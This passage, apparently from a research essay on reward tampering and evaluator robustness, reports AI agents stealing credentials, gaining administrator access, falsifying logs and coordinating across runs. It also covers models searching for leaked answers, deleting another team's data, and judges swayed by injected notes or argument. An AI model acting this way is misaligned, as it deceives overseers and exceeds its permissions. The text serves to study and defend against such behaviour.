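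These changes went further than the falsified transcripts because they affected the evaluation itself. OpenAI does not report that agents used the stolen credentials to interfere with its monitoring tool. An alert from that tool had started the investigation earlier the same day.

Some of the agents on 19 July used a different research model. They regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in the shared store, so tampering in one run had changed the conditions for another model's run. OpenAI had already tried to clean up the store once, by rebuilding it after an outage on 4 July. The rebuild erased an earlier message board, but the main research model had trained while that board existed, and its agents built a new one within days.

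### When a log is also feedback

An agent's transcript or test log is part of the feedback network if a grader reads it to decide a score. Investigators also use it as a record of what the agent did. When the agent can write to the log, a single false entry can mislead both the grader and the investigators.

The hypothetical circuit with the weakening feedback network had the same problem. Its output was too high, but an engineer who had saved only the readings would find nothing wrong with them, no matter how many there were.

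Suppose agents cheat in 200 out of 1,000 runs. In 100 of these, the log shows the cheating and the grader gives no marks. In the other 100, the agent falsifies the log and gets full marks. The developer counts only the first 100 and reports a cheating rate of 10%.

Further training discourages the cheating that the grader detects and rewards the cheating it misses. Suppose the detected cases fall from 100 to 20 while the missed cases rise from 100 to 150. The measured rate would drop from 10% to 2%, but the true rate would drop only from 20% to 17%. The developer would greatly overestimate how well the training had worked, and collecting more logs of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

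Two other kinds of record survived better in July. One was the agents' written reasoning, which they showed little interest in altering even though it described their plans openly. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their reasoning, so the agents had not learned to worry about graders reading it. But METR says their lack of concern could instead have come from reading about how such scorers usually work. If the first explanation is right, the reasoning was useful to investigators partly because OpenAI had kept it out of the training feedback.

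The other was a record held by a different organisation. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after being broken into. When the two companies compared findings, they realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

### How common is cheating now?

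The July incident involved unusual conditions, including a very persistent model and hundreds of agents in contact with one another. Models also cheat in milder ways in much more ordinary tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked.

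#### Searching for leaked answers

Many coding tests give a model an old version of real software and ask it to fix a bug that programmers have since fixed. A careless test designer may leave the later fix on the same computer. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether models look for such leaks even when there are none. Gui took 20 tasks from the large software projects Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, removed the later history, blocked the internet and made the environment read-only. Gui then ran eight models three times on each task, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a separate baseline.

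Nearly all of the eight models searched for the answer, usually after trying to solve the task and making no progress. Some looked through the project's history for the later fix, some examined storage that programmers rarely need to read, and some searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy or the hidden tests. Searches were more common on the harder tasks, and no model searched on two of the easier ones.

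The models varied widely. MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched through installed software on eight of nine tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM, while Kimi K2.7 Code did so on none. These counts leave out one task where such a search was a normal part of the work. Claude Opus 4.8 did nothing that Gui counted as cheating on any of the 20 tasks. The study excluded OpenAI's GPT models because they were incompatible with the software that ran the tests.

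In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this is gaming, because copying a leaked answer changes neither the test nor the information the grader receives. The models in this study could not have changed any files. Some of the conduct would be acceptable elsewhere, since it is usually sensible for a programmer to check whether someone has already fixed a fault. It is cheating here because the test is meant to measure whether the model can work out the fix.

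Gui interprets the searches as a shortcut that the models learned in training environments where answers did leak. That is plausible, and OpenAI's investigation found a case in which an agent that had to recreate a hidden piece of software during training gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. But Gui did not examine how the eight models were trained, so the study can't confirm that they learned the shortcut this way.

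#### Gray Swan's comparison

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares 20 models by how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). The figures below come from Gray Swan and two news reports on its results, Faisal's and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

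| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates include more than tampering. Gray Swan also counts an agent as cheating if it reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using. That was harmful and outside its authority, but it did not alter a measurement. The totals do not show how much of the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% comes from interference with scorers.

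### Do more capable models tamper more?

Several findings suggest that cheating and unauthorised actions become more common with further training and in newer models. OpenAI found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code, became more common over a training run that contributed to its main research model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. In Gui's study, Kimi K3 searched for answers on three of the nine FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, while the older Kimi K2.7 Code did so on none.

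Gray Swan's results, however, suggest that capability alone does not make models cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable public models, and both have low rates of cheating. Gui's baseline, Claude Opus 4.8, was also a strong model and did not search for answers.

How a developer trains and instructs a model clearly affects how it behaves. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100, even though the model was equally capable in both conditions. This was OpenAI's own preliminary test, but even a much smaller effect would make it hard to attribute differences between models to capability alone.

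A fixed set of tasks can also make a capable model seem less prone to cheating than it is. Models mostly cheat when they get stuck, and a better model gets stuck less often. Suppose two models cheat on 40% of the tasks they cannot solve and never on the others. If one cannot solve half of the tasks and the other cannot solve a tenth, their cheating rates are 20% and 4%, although they respond to failure in the same way. A fairer comparison would give every model impossible tasks, as many in ExploitGym accidentally were.

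A low rate of attempts is also weak evidence that little tampering succeeds. A model that tries to tamper in half of its runs and succeeds in 1% of those attempts tampers successfully five times in 1,000 runs, while a model that tries in 1% of its runs and succeeds in 80% of those attempts does so eight times. A test that counted only attempts would give the second model a rate fifty times lower.

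Current evidence therefore does not establish that more capable models *try* to tamper more often. The evidence is better that capability increases what they can achieve when they do. Denison's model edited a file in a simulation, whereas two years later OpenAI's agents took over part of a working evaluation system. The number of agents also mattered. METR thought a single agent of similar ability probably could not have matched the group's results, even with much more time. A cheating rate for agents working alone would not measure the risk from agents working as a group.

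## What happens when the judge is itself a model?

Human raters get tired, shift their standards and sometimes come to believe a model's claims. A developer can avoid this drift by using a model with frozen parameters as the judge, so that the same rule applies to every answer. But the judge's input still includes text written by the system being judged, and that text can get a high score for reasons unrelated to quality.

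### Why developers use model judges

A reward model learns from people's choices and returns a number. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that receives the question, the answer and written instructions, and returns a verdict. Its instructions often include a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether a medical answer mentions side effects. The reward is then the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met.

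Developers use model judges mainly because people are slow and expensive. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that developers typically collect human ratings in advance, so as training continues, the ratings describe an increasingly outdated version of the model. Reinforcement learning also needs many scores. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared training runs over 600 steps, with 16 answers to each prompt. If each step used 100 prompts, someone would have to read 960,000 answers, which would take 16,000 hours at a minute each. Cost also led Yang, Guo and colleagues to train against GPT-4o-mini, because their stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 20 times as expensive and they could afford it only for periodic checks.

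Freezing the judge prevents one answer from affecting how it judges the next. A user whom the coding assistant has misled, by contrast, may go on approving faulty programs. But a frozen judge's mistakes are harder to average out than those of a thousand raters, whose quirks partly cancel, because every copy of the judge makes the same mistakes.

### What sways a model judge

Early tests used answers that were obviously worthless. *Judging the Judges* (2024) had models grade replies that said only "Yes" or "Sure", or that repeated the question. Some judges marked many of these replies correct, notably Llama-2 70B, even though it agreed relatively well with people on ordinary answers. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues showed that "null models", which give the same reply to every question, could win surprisingly often on some automatic benchmarks, as *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) recounts.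 High agreement with people on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence of how a judge will grade strange ones.

A 2024 survey, *From Generation to Judgment*, found that language-model judges consistently tend to prefer answers that are longer, better formatted or more authoritative-looking.

Newer judges are still easy to sway in some ways. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports tests in which researchers rewrote answers in an emotional tone while keeping the content. GPT-5.6 without reasoning kept only 9% of its verdicts after angry rewrites, and Claude Opus kept about 42% after sad ones. The rates were nearly the same on the rewrites the researchers audited, so damaged content does not explain the effect. Fake citations did less harm, and several models built specifically for making decisions kept 72–82% of their verdicts when answers contained them.

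Some answers in the same tests contained a note addressed to the evaluator. The note worked against the small model Qwen3.5-4B 77.3% of the time. Claude Haiku's accuracy instead rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because it marked down answers that contained one. This is sensible as long as only bad answers contain such notes.

#### Arguing with the judge

*Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested whether nine leading models would stand by their verdicts when someone disputed them. The models judged, for example, whether a text was toxic or whether an AI had written it. Repeating the question or making trivial changes to the prompt altered only 2–9% of their verdicts. When told repeatedly that three independent reviewers disagreed, the models changed 19–71% of their verdicts, depending on the task. When another model argued against the verdict and adapted its arguments to the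 judge's replies, the range was 62–91%.

Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest verdicts of any judge when questions were repeated, at 2%, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. Repeating a question is therefore a poor test of how easily someone can talk a judge out of its answer.

Most of the changes made the verdicts worse, partly because judges are usually right to begin with. If a judge is right on 80% of items and someone disputes every verdict, four-fifths of the arguments will be for the wrong answer. The rates overstate the everyday risk, because the researchers chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain. The result matters less in training, where a judge normally scores a finished answer without discussing it, than when an agent can reply to the model that supervises it. A frozen judge then has a kind of memory, because what it read earlier in the conversation affects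 its later verdicts until a new conversation begins.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

A judge that has the same blind spots as the system it judges can also go wrong, even if nothing in the answer sways it. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, using the standards it applies to employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met those standards. A model that falls short at this work may overlook the same shortcomings when judging it.

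An example from an earlier round of these tests suggests how that could happen. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Another copy of the model, asked to grade the report, might well interpret the failures the same way and give credit for the finding.

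Shared mistakes also reduce the value of a second judge. If two judges each miss 20% of faults, only 4% get past both when their misses are independent, but 20% do when they miss the same faults.

Some judges also favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which more advanced models were no less inclined to do this and were sometimes more so.

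### Over-optimisation

A judge's flaws might do little harm if it scored only ordinary answers, but training actively favours answers that the judge overrates. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Optimisation can raise the score by raising any of the three. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which a higher score means lower true quality.

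Noise alone usually can't cause this. Suppose that true quality and noise both follow bell curves with equal spread. Answers that score 2 points above average will then be 1 point better than average, on average, and answers that score 4 points above will be 2 points better. The scores overstate the gains, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Quality can fall only if the relation between score and quality changes as scores rise.

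*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If longer answers were better in the examples a reward model was trained on, the model may score longer answers higher at any length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in those examples, at lengths where adding more no longer helps.

#### Measuring the curve

Gao and his colleagues wanted to measure this effect but could not afford enough human ratings, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

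They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* selection. To measure how far selection moves answers from the model's normal behaviour, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-*n* selection it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Let δ be the square root of this number. True quality, as measured by the gold model, followed

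true quality = δ(a − bδ),

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model being optimised. The first term gives the early improvement, and the second eventually outweighs it. Quality peaks at δ = a/(2b).

To see the shape, take a = 1 and b = 0.3, which are invented values, and let the judge's score simply equal δ. (Gao and colleagues found that the real score rose in roughly, but not exactly, a straight line.)

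| Answers to choose from | Judge's score | True quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 | 1.77 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 | 3.00 |

Quality is highest when the judge chooses from 43 answers. With 60,000, the judge's score is nearly twice as high, but most of the improvement in quality has disappeared. A developer who saw only the judge's score would have no reason to stop at 43.

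Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data from up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula describes averages, and results for single questions are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer the judge scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with 0.23 from the judge and 0.48 from the gold model. The highest out of 100 was a confused sentence about tornadoes, with 0.90 from the judge and −0.34 from the gold model.

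Under reinforcement learning, true quality also rose and then fell, but the formula was slightly different: δ(a − b ln δ). Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so policies could be optimised against them further before true quality began to fall. In these experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model did not improve true quality at any given distance from it, and worked like stopping training earlier.

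These results come from models of the GPT-3 generation. The gold model stood in for people, so the curves do not include any gap between its scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a judge, which theirs could not.

#### The same curve with written criteria

The same pattern appeared in Yang, Guo and colleagues' experiments with rubrics, which might seem harder to exploit than a reward model's learned preferences because they state what counts as a good answer. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then tested it on medical questions from another source. The score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. The score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took no part in the training, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over the last 200 steps. Claude's score fell much more steeply on science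 questions, from 67.5% to about 46%.

A judge that was always too harsh or too generous by the same amount would shift the whole curve without changing its shape. The downturn is therefore better evidence of exploitation than the size of the gap between the judges, although a judge whose errors changed during training could also cause a downturn.

Part of the problem is that a rubric rewards the same things at every step. If many prompts include the criterion "well-organized", a model can learn to open every answer with a tidy list. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore removed a random selection of the criteria at each step. With about half removed, the science model's average score late in training was 57.4%, compared with 50.4% when all the criteria were kept. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with all the criteria.

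Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the fault lies with the judge or the rubric. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models from different companies then checked each criterion the training judge newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of these criteria that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science.

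The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made much the same kinds. They often accepted an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. A better judge may therefore make the same kinds of mistakes as a worse one, but less often.

Even the strong judge did not ensure better answers. In medicine, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubric. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

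The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it might mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. The panel also consists of models, so people might not fully agree with its verdict. But even a judge that applies an incomplete rubric accurately will still reward the wrong answers.

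### Why more gain is different

More gain brings an amplifier's output closer to the value set by the feedback network. When β was 1% too high, raising the open-loop gain from 50,000 to a million left the resulting error at about 1%. In the worked curve above, however, raising the number of answers from 4 to 60,000 increased the judge's overestimate from 0.19 to 3.00.

The difference is partly that selection, like a reward for agreement, has no target at which to stop. The resistors are also about equally accurate at 1 volt and at 10, while a judge is most reliable on answers like those it learned from, and optimisation produces answers less like those. The invented circuit with the weakening network behaved more like a judge, because its error grew with the target.

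A developer can therefore use as much gain as an amplifier can stably provide, but has to decide how hard to optimise against a judge. To decide, the developer needs a measure of quality other than the judge's score, such as the occasional checks by Claude Sonnet.

### Setting models against each other

Some researchers try to use persuasion rather than protect the judge from it. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, who may be a person or another model. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors. The researchers hope that a judge who could not find a flaw unaided can recognise it when a debater points it out.

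Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read and quote from a long passage that the judge could not see. After a debate, model judges answered 76% of questions correctly, compared with 48% without help, and human judges answered 88% correctly, compared with 60%. Making the debaters more persuasive helped judges find the right answer.

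Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments in which judges did worse with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In one set of consultancies with people, many errors arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent in a debate could have pointed to.

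That advantage depends on what the judge can already see. Elasky and colleagues note that debate helped less in earlier experiments when the judge could also read the passage, so some of the benefit came from retrieving evidence. They tested a harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. A strong model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy of that model acts as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the answer, and a weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct.

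Their measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last column of the table compares debate with consultancy.

| Task | Strong model | Judge | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
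| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

The two small changes were not statistically significant. In the three pairings that improved, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A critic reviewing a program, for instance, could supply an input that made the program fail, and the judge could check that input. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from one independent critique. With only five pairings, these explanations are tentative.

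Other recent results are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological discoveries, and over 40 experiments with language models. People benefited from debate, but most model judges showed no comparable gain. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance.

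A debate may also be too complicated for a weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two strong models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's performance by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The stronger judges could probably learn from the conflict itself. Cooperating models that share a blind spot can also agree on a wrong answer.

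#### Training answers that a weak judge can check

Debate can help a judge without changing the judge or the debaters, whereas prover–verifier training changes both the judge and the model it judges. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) had a strong model, the prover, write solutions to maths problems, while a small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether each solution was correct. The prover earned reward in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in a "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that fooled it. The verifier then trained on the sneaky solutions, and the cycle repeated.

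The aim is to make the helpful prover's reasoning easy to check and the verifier harder to fool. Unlike an ordinary frozen judge, the verifier learns from the answers that exploit it. But training it requires knowing which solutions were wrong, so the method works most directly on problems with known answers.

#### When persuasive skill helps

Persuasive skill helped Khan's judges because both sides had it and the truth was easier to support with evidence. It misleads judges when nobody argues the other side. In *Jagged Judges*, a lone persuader changed most verdicts and usually made them worse. Adding an opponent doesn't help much if it misses the same errors as the judge, or if the judge merely repeats the opponent's claims.

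The judge also has to keep up with the models it oversees. Elasky and colleagues cite a comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues (2025), in which overseers succeeded less often in every game as the model they oversaw grew stronger. Debate had the highest success rate at a given difference in ability between overseer and model.

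## Which designs keep the evaluator out of the system's reach, and what do they cost?

A system's output can influence even an accurate evaluator. Some designs block that influence. Others allow it but set up training so that the system gains nothing from it. Where neither is possible, a developer can compare several measurements or look for signs of tampering.

### Isolation

The simplest approach is to put the evaluator where the system can't reach it. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft. An agent has between 4 and 18 hours in a workspace with documentation and usually some example cases. When it finishes, the benchmark freezes the files the task required and passes only those to a separate, offline verifier, which scores the work on hidden cases. The verifier uses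 its own clean copy of the checking code, so any edits the agent made to a test program in its workspace don't reach it.

Cole and colleagues audited all 2,912 runs. Language models read every run, and people checked each counted finding by hand. In 38 runs (1.3%), an agent had tried to raise its score without doing the intended work. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. A model called Inkling, for example, tried to hide changes outside the permitted folders by altering a program that collects changed files. GPT-6.1 Sol tried to reconstruct hidden answers by guessing the random seeds that generated them, but failed.

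Eight other attempts did earn some reward, which the researchers then set to zero. Six came from a task that asked for a program to turn unfamiliar drawings into three-dimensional models. The agents submitted programs that returned stored copies of the public examples. Isolating the evaluator does not prevent this kind of gaming, but hidden cases limit the reward it can earn. In seven runs, Gemini 4 Argon wrote shortcuts for the functions in a public set of examples, and all seven failed the hidden checks. Hidden cases also matter for ordinary work. On the 21 tasks that allowed a comparison, finished work scored an average of 18 points higher on the cases the agents could see than on the hidden ones.

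The result depends on the boundary holding. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the cluster that supported their sandboxes, so using a separate machine does not guarantee that agents can't reach it. The verifier also has to run the programs that agents submit, which gives them a limited way to reach it. Cole and colleagues tried to find such weaknesses in advance by telling agents to maximise their scores without doing the work, sometimes giving them the verifier's source code. Their audit could still have missed a successful attempt.

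The agents had no live internet access and could not download software. They could search a snapshot of the web, but five models scored about the same with the snapshot as without it, so losing the live web probably made little difference. A bigger drawback is that the verifier can only score work by running it, comparing shapes or simulating it. Someone also has to build the hidden cases. Domain experts wrote the tasks, three people had to approve each one, and only 26 of roughly 400 that passed the automated checks made it into the benchmark. Many of the others may have been too easy or otherwise unsuitable, so their exclusion can't all be attributed to isolation.

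Tests are easier to isolate from an agent than human raters are. A developer can restore a test program from a clean copy and run it without using the agent's explanation as input. A rater has to read an answer to judge it, and the developer can't reset the rater's opinions afterward. Using a new rater who has never talked to the coding assistant would remove the effect of months of friendly conversation, but that rater could still believe a misleading explanation.

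### Decoupled approval

Even if the system has to be able to affect its evaluator, training can be arranged so that tampering brings no advantage. For example, a supervisor can approve or reject each action before the system takes it, so that any tampering happens only after the supervisor has judged the proposal. The drawback is that the system has to wait for a person at every step.

Uesato and colleagues get a similar benefit without the wait by asking about one action while the system takes another. Each training step works like this:

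1. The model draws an action to take. Separately, it draws a second action, the query, using the same probabilities.
2. It carries out the first action.
3. The supervisor scores the query, judging how good that action would have been in the original situation.
4. Training uses the score to make the query more or less likely. It does not reinforce the action that the model took, unless the two happen to be the same.

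The supervisor's approval score covers an action's long-term consequences, so the model only has to choose the action with the highest score at each step.

The method relies on an assumption about the corrupt-feedback model, in which the system's actions can alter the feedback it observes. Tampering may raise or lower the feedback by any amount, but it must shift the answer to every query equally. Let π(k) be the probability that the model chooses action k, d(k) the true approval of k, and c the shift caused by the action actually taken. The update to the model's parameters is

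η × (d(k) + c) × ∇ln π(k),

where η is the size of the training step and ∇ln π(k) is the direction in parameter space that makes k more likely. Because the model draws the action and the query independently, the average update separates into two parts:

η × average of [d(k) × ∇ln π(k)] + η × (average c) × (average of ∇ln π(k)).

The first part is the effect training would have if the feedback were not tampered with. The second part is zero because π(k) × ∇ln π(k) equals ∇π(k), the change in the probability of k. The probabilities of all the actions always add up to one, so these changes add up to zero. Tampering therefore has no effect, on average, on what the model learns.

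#### A worked example

Suppose honest work earns an approval of 1. Tampering earns 0, but it adds 10 to whatever feedback the supervisor gives next. There are four combinations of action and query:

| Action taken | Feedback on a query about honesty | Feedback on a query about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |

Ordinary training always queries the action the model has just taken, so honesty scores 1, tampering scores 10, and training favours tampering. With independent queries, honesty scores 1 more than tampering in both rows. If the model tampers with probability p, queries about honesty average 1 + 10p and queries about tampering average 10p, so the difference is 1 for any p.

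A single update can still make tampering more likely if the model tampers, the query happens to be about tampering, and the feedback is 10. Over many updates, equally inflated feedback on honest queries cancels this effect, much as the changes in matched resistors cancel when they warm together.

#### When a rater comes to approve of persuasion

The cancellation fails if tampering helps some answers more than others. For example, if the model persuades its rater that persuasion is good, the rater still gives honest work a score of 1 but now gives persuasion a score of 10.

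| Action taken | Feedback on a query about honesty | Feedback on a query about persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 0 |
| Persuasion | 1 | 10 |

If the model persuades with probability p, queries about persuasion average 10p and queries about honesty average 1. Training reduces persuasion if p starts below 10% and increases it if p starts above 10%. The outcome depends on the starting point, as it did for the invented circuit whose output ran away above 887.3.

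Memory makes the threshold much lower. If the rater stays persuaded for the next 20 queries and the model persuades only 1% of the time, the rater will already be persuaded on about 18% of queries, and persuasion will earn an average of 1.8. The threshold is then a starting rate of about half a percent.

Uesato and colleagues call these actions self-aggrandizing and say their own assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that decoupling can still work if such actions are rare enough, as the example suggests. A coding assistant's user is a hard case, because an argument for a way of working naturally raises the user's opinion of it.

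#### Results in REALab

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, the simulated world that stores feedback as the distance between two movable blocks. An agent had to collect small apples worth 1 point each and then open a door to a large apple worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever wrong by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
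|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

In the last row, the baseline, an agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain by moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes. Decoupled approval matched that rate. In a version of the experiment with a different learning method, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

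Approval alone achieved most of the improvement. Agents trained with it had no reason to look for chances to tamper, so they tampered only when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples. Decoupling then removed much of the incentive to tamper in those cases.

These agents had an unusually good supervisor, because their approval scores came from a network trained with direct access to the true rewards. Training took about 100 million steps. No person could supply that many scores, although Uesato and colleagues point to approval-based systems that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. Decoupling also makes the supervisor's job harder. A supervisor who watches an assistant edit a program can see the result, but when asked about an edit the assistant did not make, the supervisor has to imagine what would have happened.

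### Judging plans by the present reward function

Designers can make a system that plans ahead indifferent to future changes in its reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. The system predicts where each plan would lead and scores the predicted outcome with its current reward function. If a plan includes changing the reward function, the new version does not affect the plan's score.

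In the grid with adjustable settings, an ordinary agent does best by switching the diamond setting and delivering two rocks and a diamond. The present settings wrongly value rocks at +1 and diamonds at −1, so that delivery is worth 1 by those settings, while two rocks alone are worth 2. An agent that judges outcomes by the present settings therefore has no reason to make the switch.

The present settings are still wrong, however, and the agent will deliver rocks unless it visits the user, who would correct the settings. Whether it visits depends on how it predicts its own future behaviour. One version predicts that, once corrected, it would deliver diamonds, which its present settings count as a loss, so it walks around the user and delivers the rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, such an agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve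 it. This protects the reward function from accidental changes, but it also makes a bad one harder to correct.

The other version plans as if its current reward function will never change. It has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings, so in the grid it receives the correction and delivers the diamond. The drawback is that it may have to undo its own work. Because it doesn't plan for the correction, it may spend an hour moving rocks into the goal area and then another hour moving them out.

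Both versions depend on two conditions that are easy to overlook. First, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's choices. If other people can inspect the reward function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Second, the score of a predicted outcome must depend only on the state of the world, not on whichever reward function is in force at the time. The version that preserves its reward function also requires that the settings reveal nothing about how the world will change.

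Everitt and colleagues support these claims with causal diagrams and the small grid, not with large trained systems. The design also requires a reward function that the agent can apply to imagined futures. A developer can supply one if the reward is a program, but a user's reaction to an answer that nobody has written yet is much harder to compute. The design protects the scoring rule but not the information that goes into it, so an agent might still cover its camera with pictures of diamonds.

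#### Feedback from a world without the agent's influence

Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that expect corrections and do not resist them. One kind treats the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed but unknown goal. Because the agent can't change that goal, its only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. Another kind uses the reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a harmless, fixed course of action. Persuading the user in the real world does not change that function.

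These agents have problems of their own. An agent that wants better information might interrogate the user by force. One that misunderstands how people express their wishes might dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The agent that imagines a harmless course of action may ignore a correction the user would not have made in that imagined world. Both designs can also require a lot of computation.

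### Approving steps by foresight

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for rewards that arrive later. This is how a system learns to prepare, and also how it learns to spend several steps weakening an evaluator before taking advantage of it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. (The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.) Training rewards each step only for

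immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, which the overseer must give without seeing what the step leads to. The system can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance.

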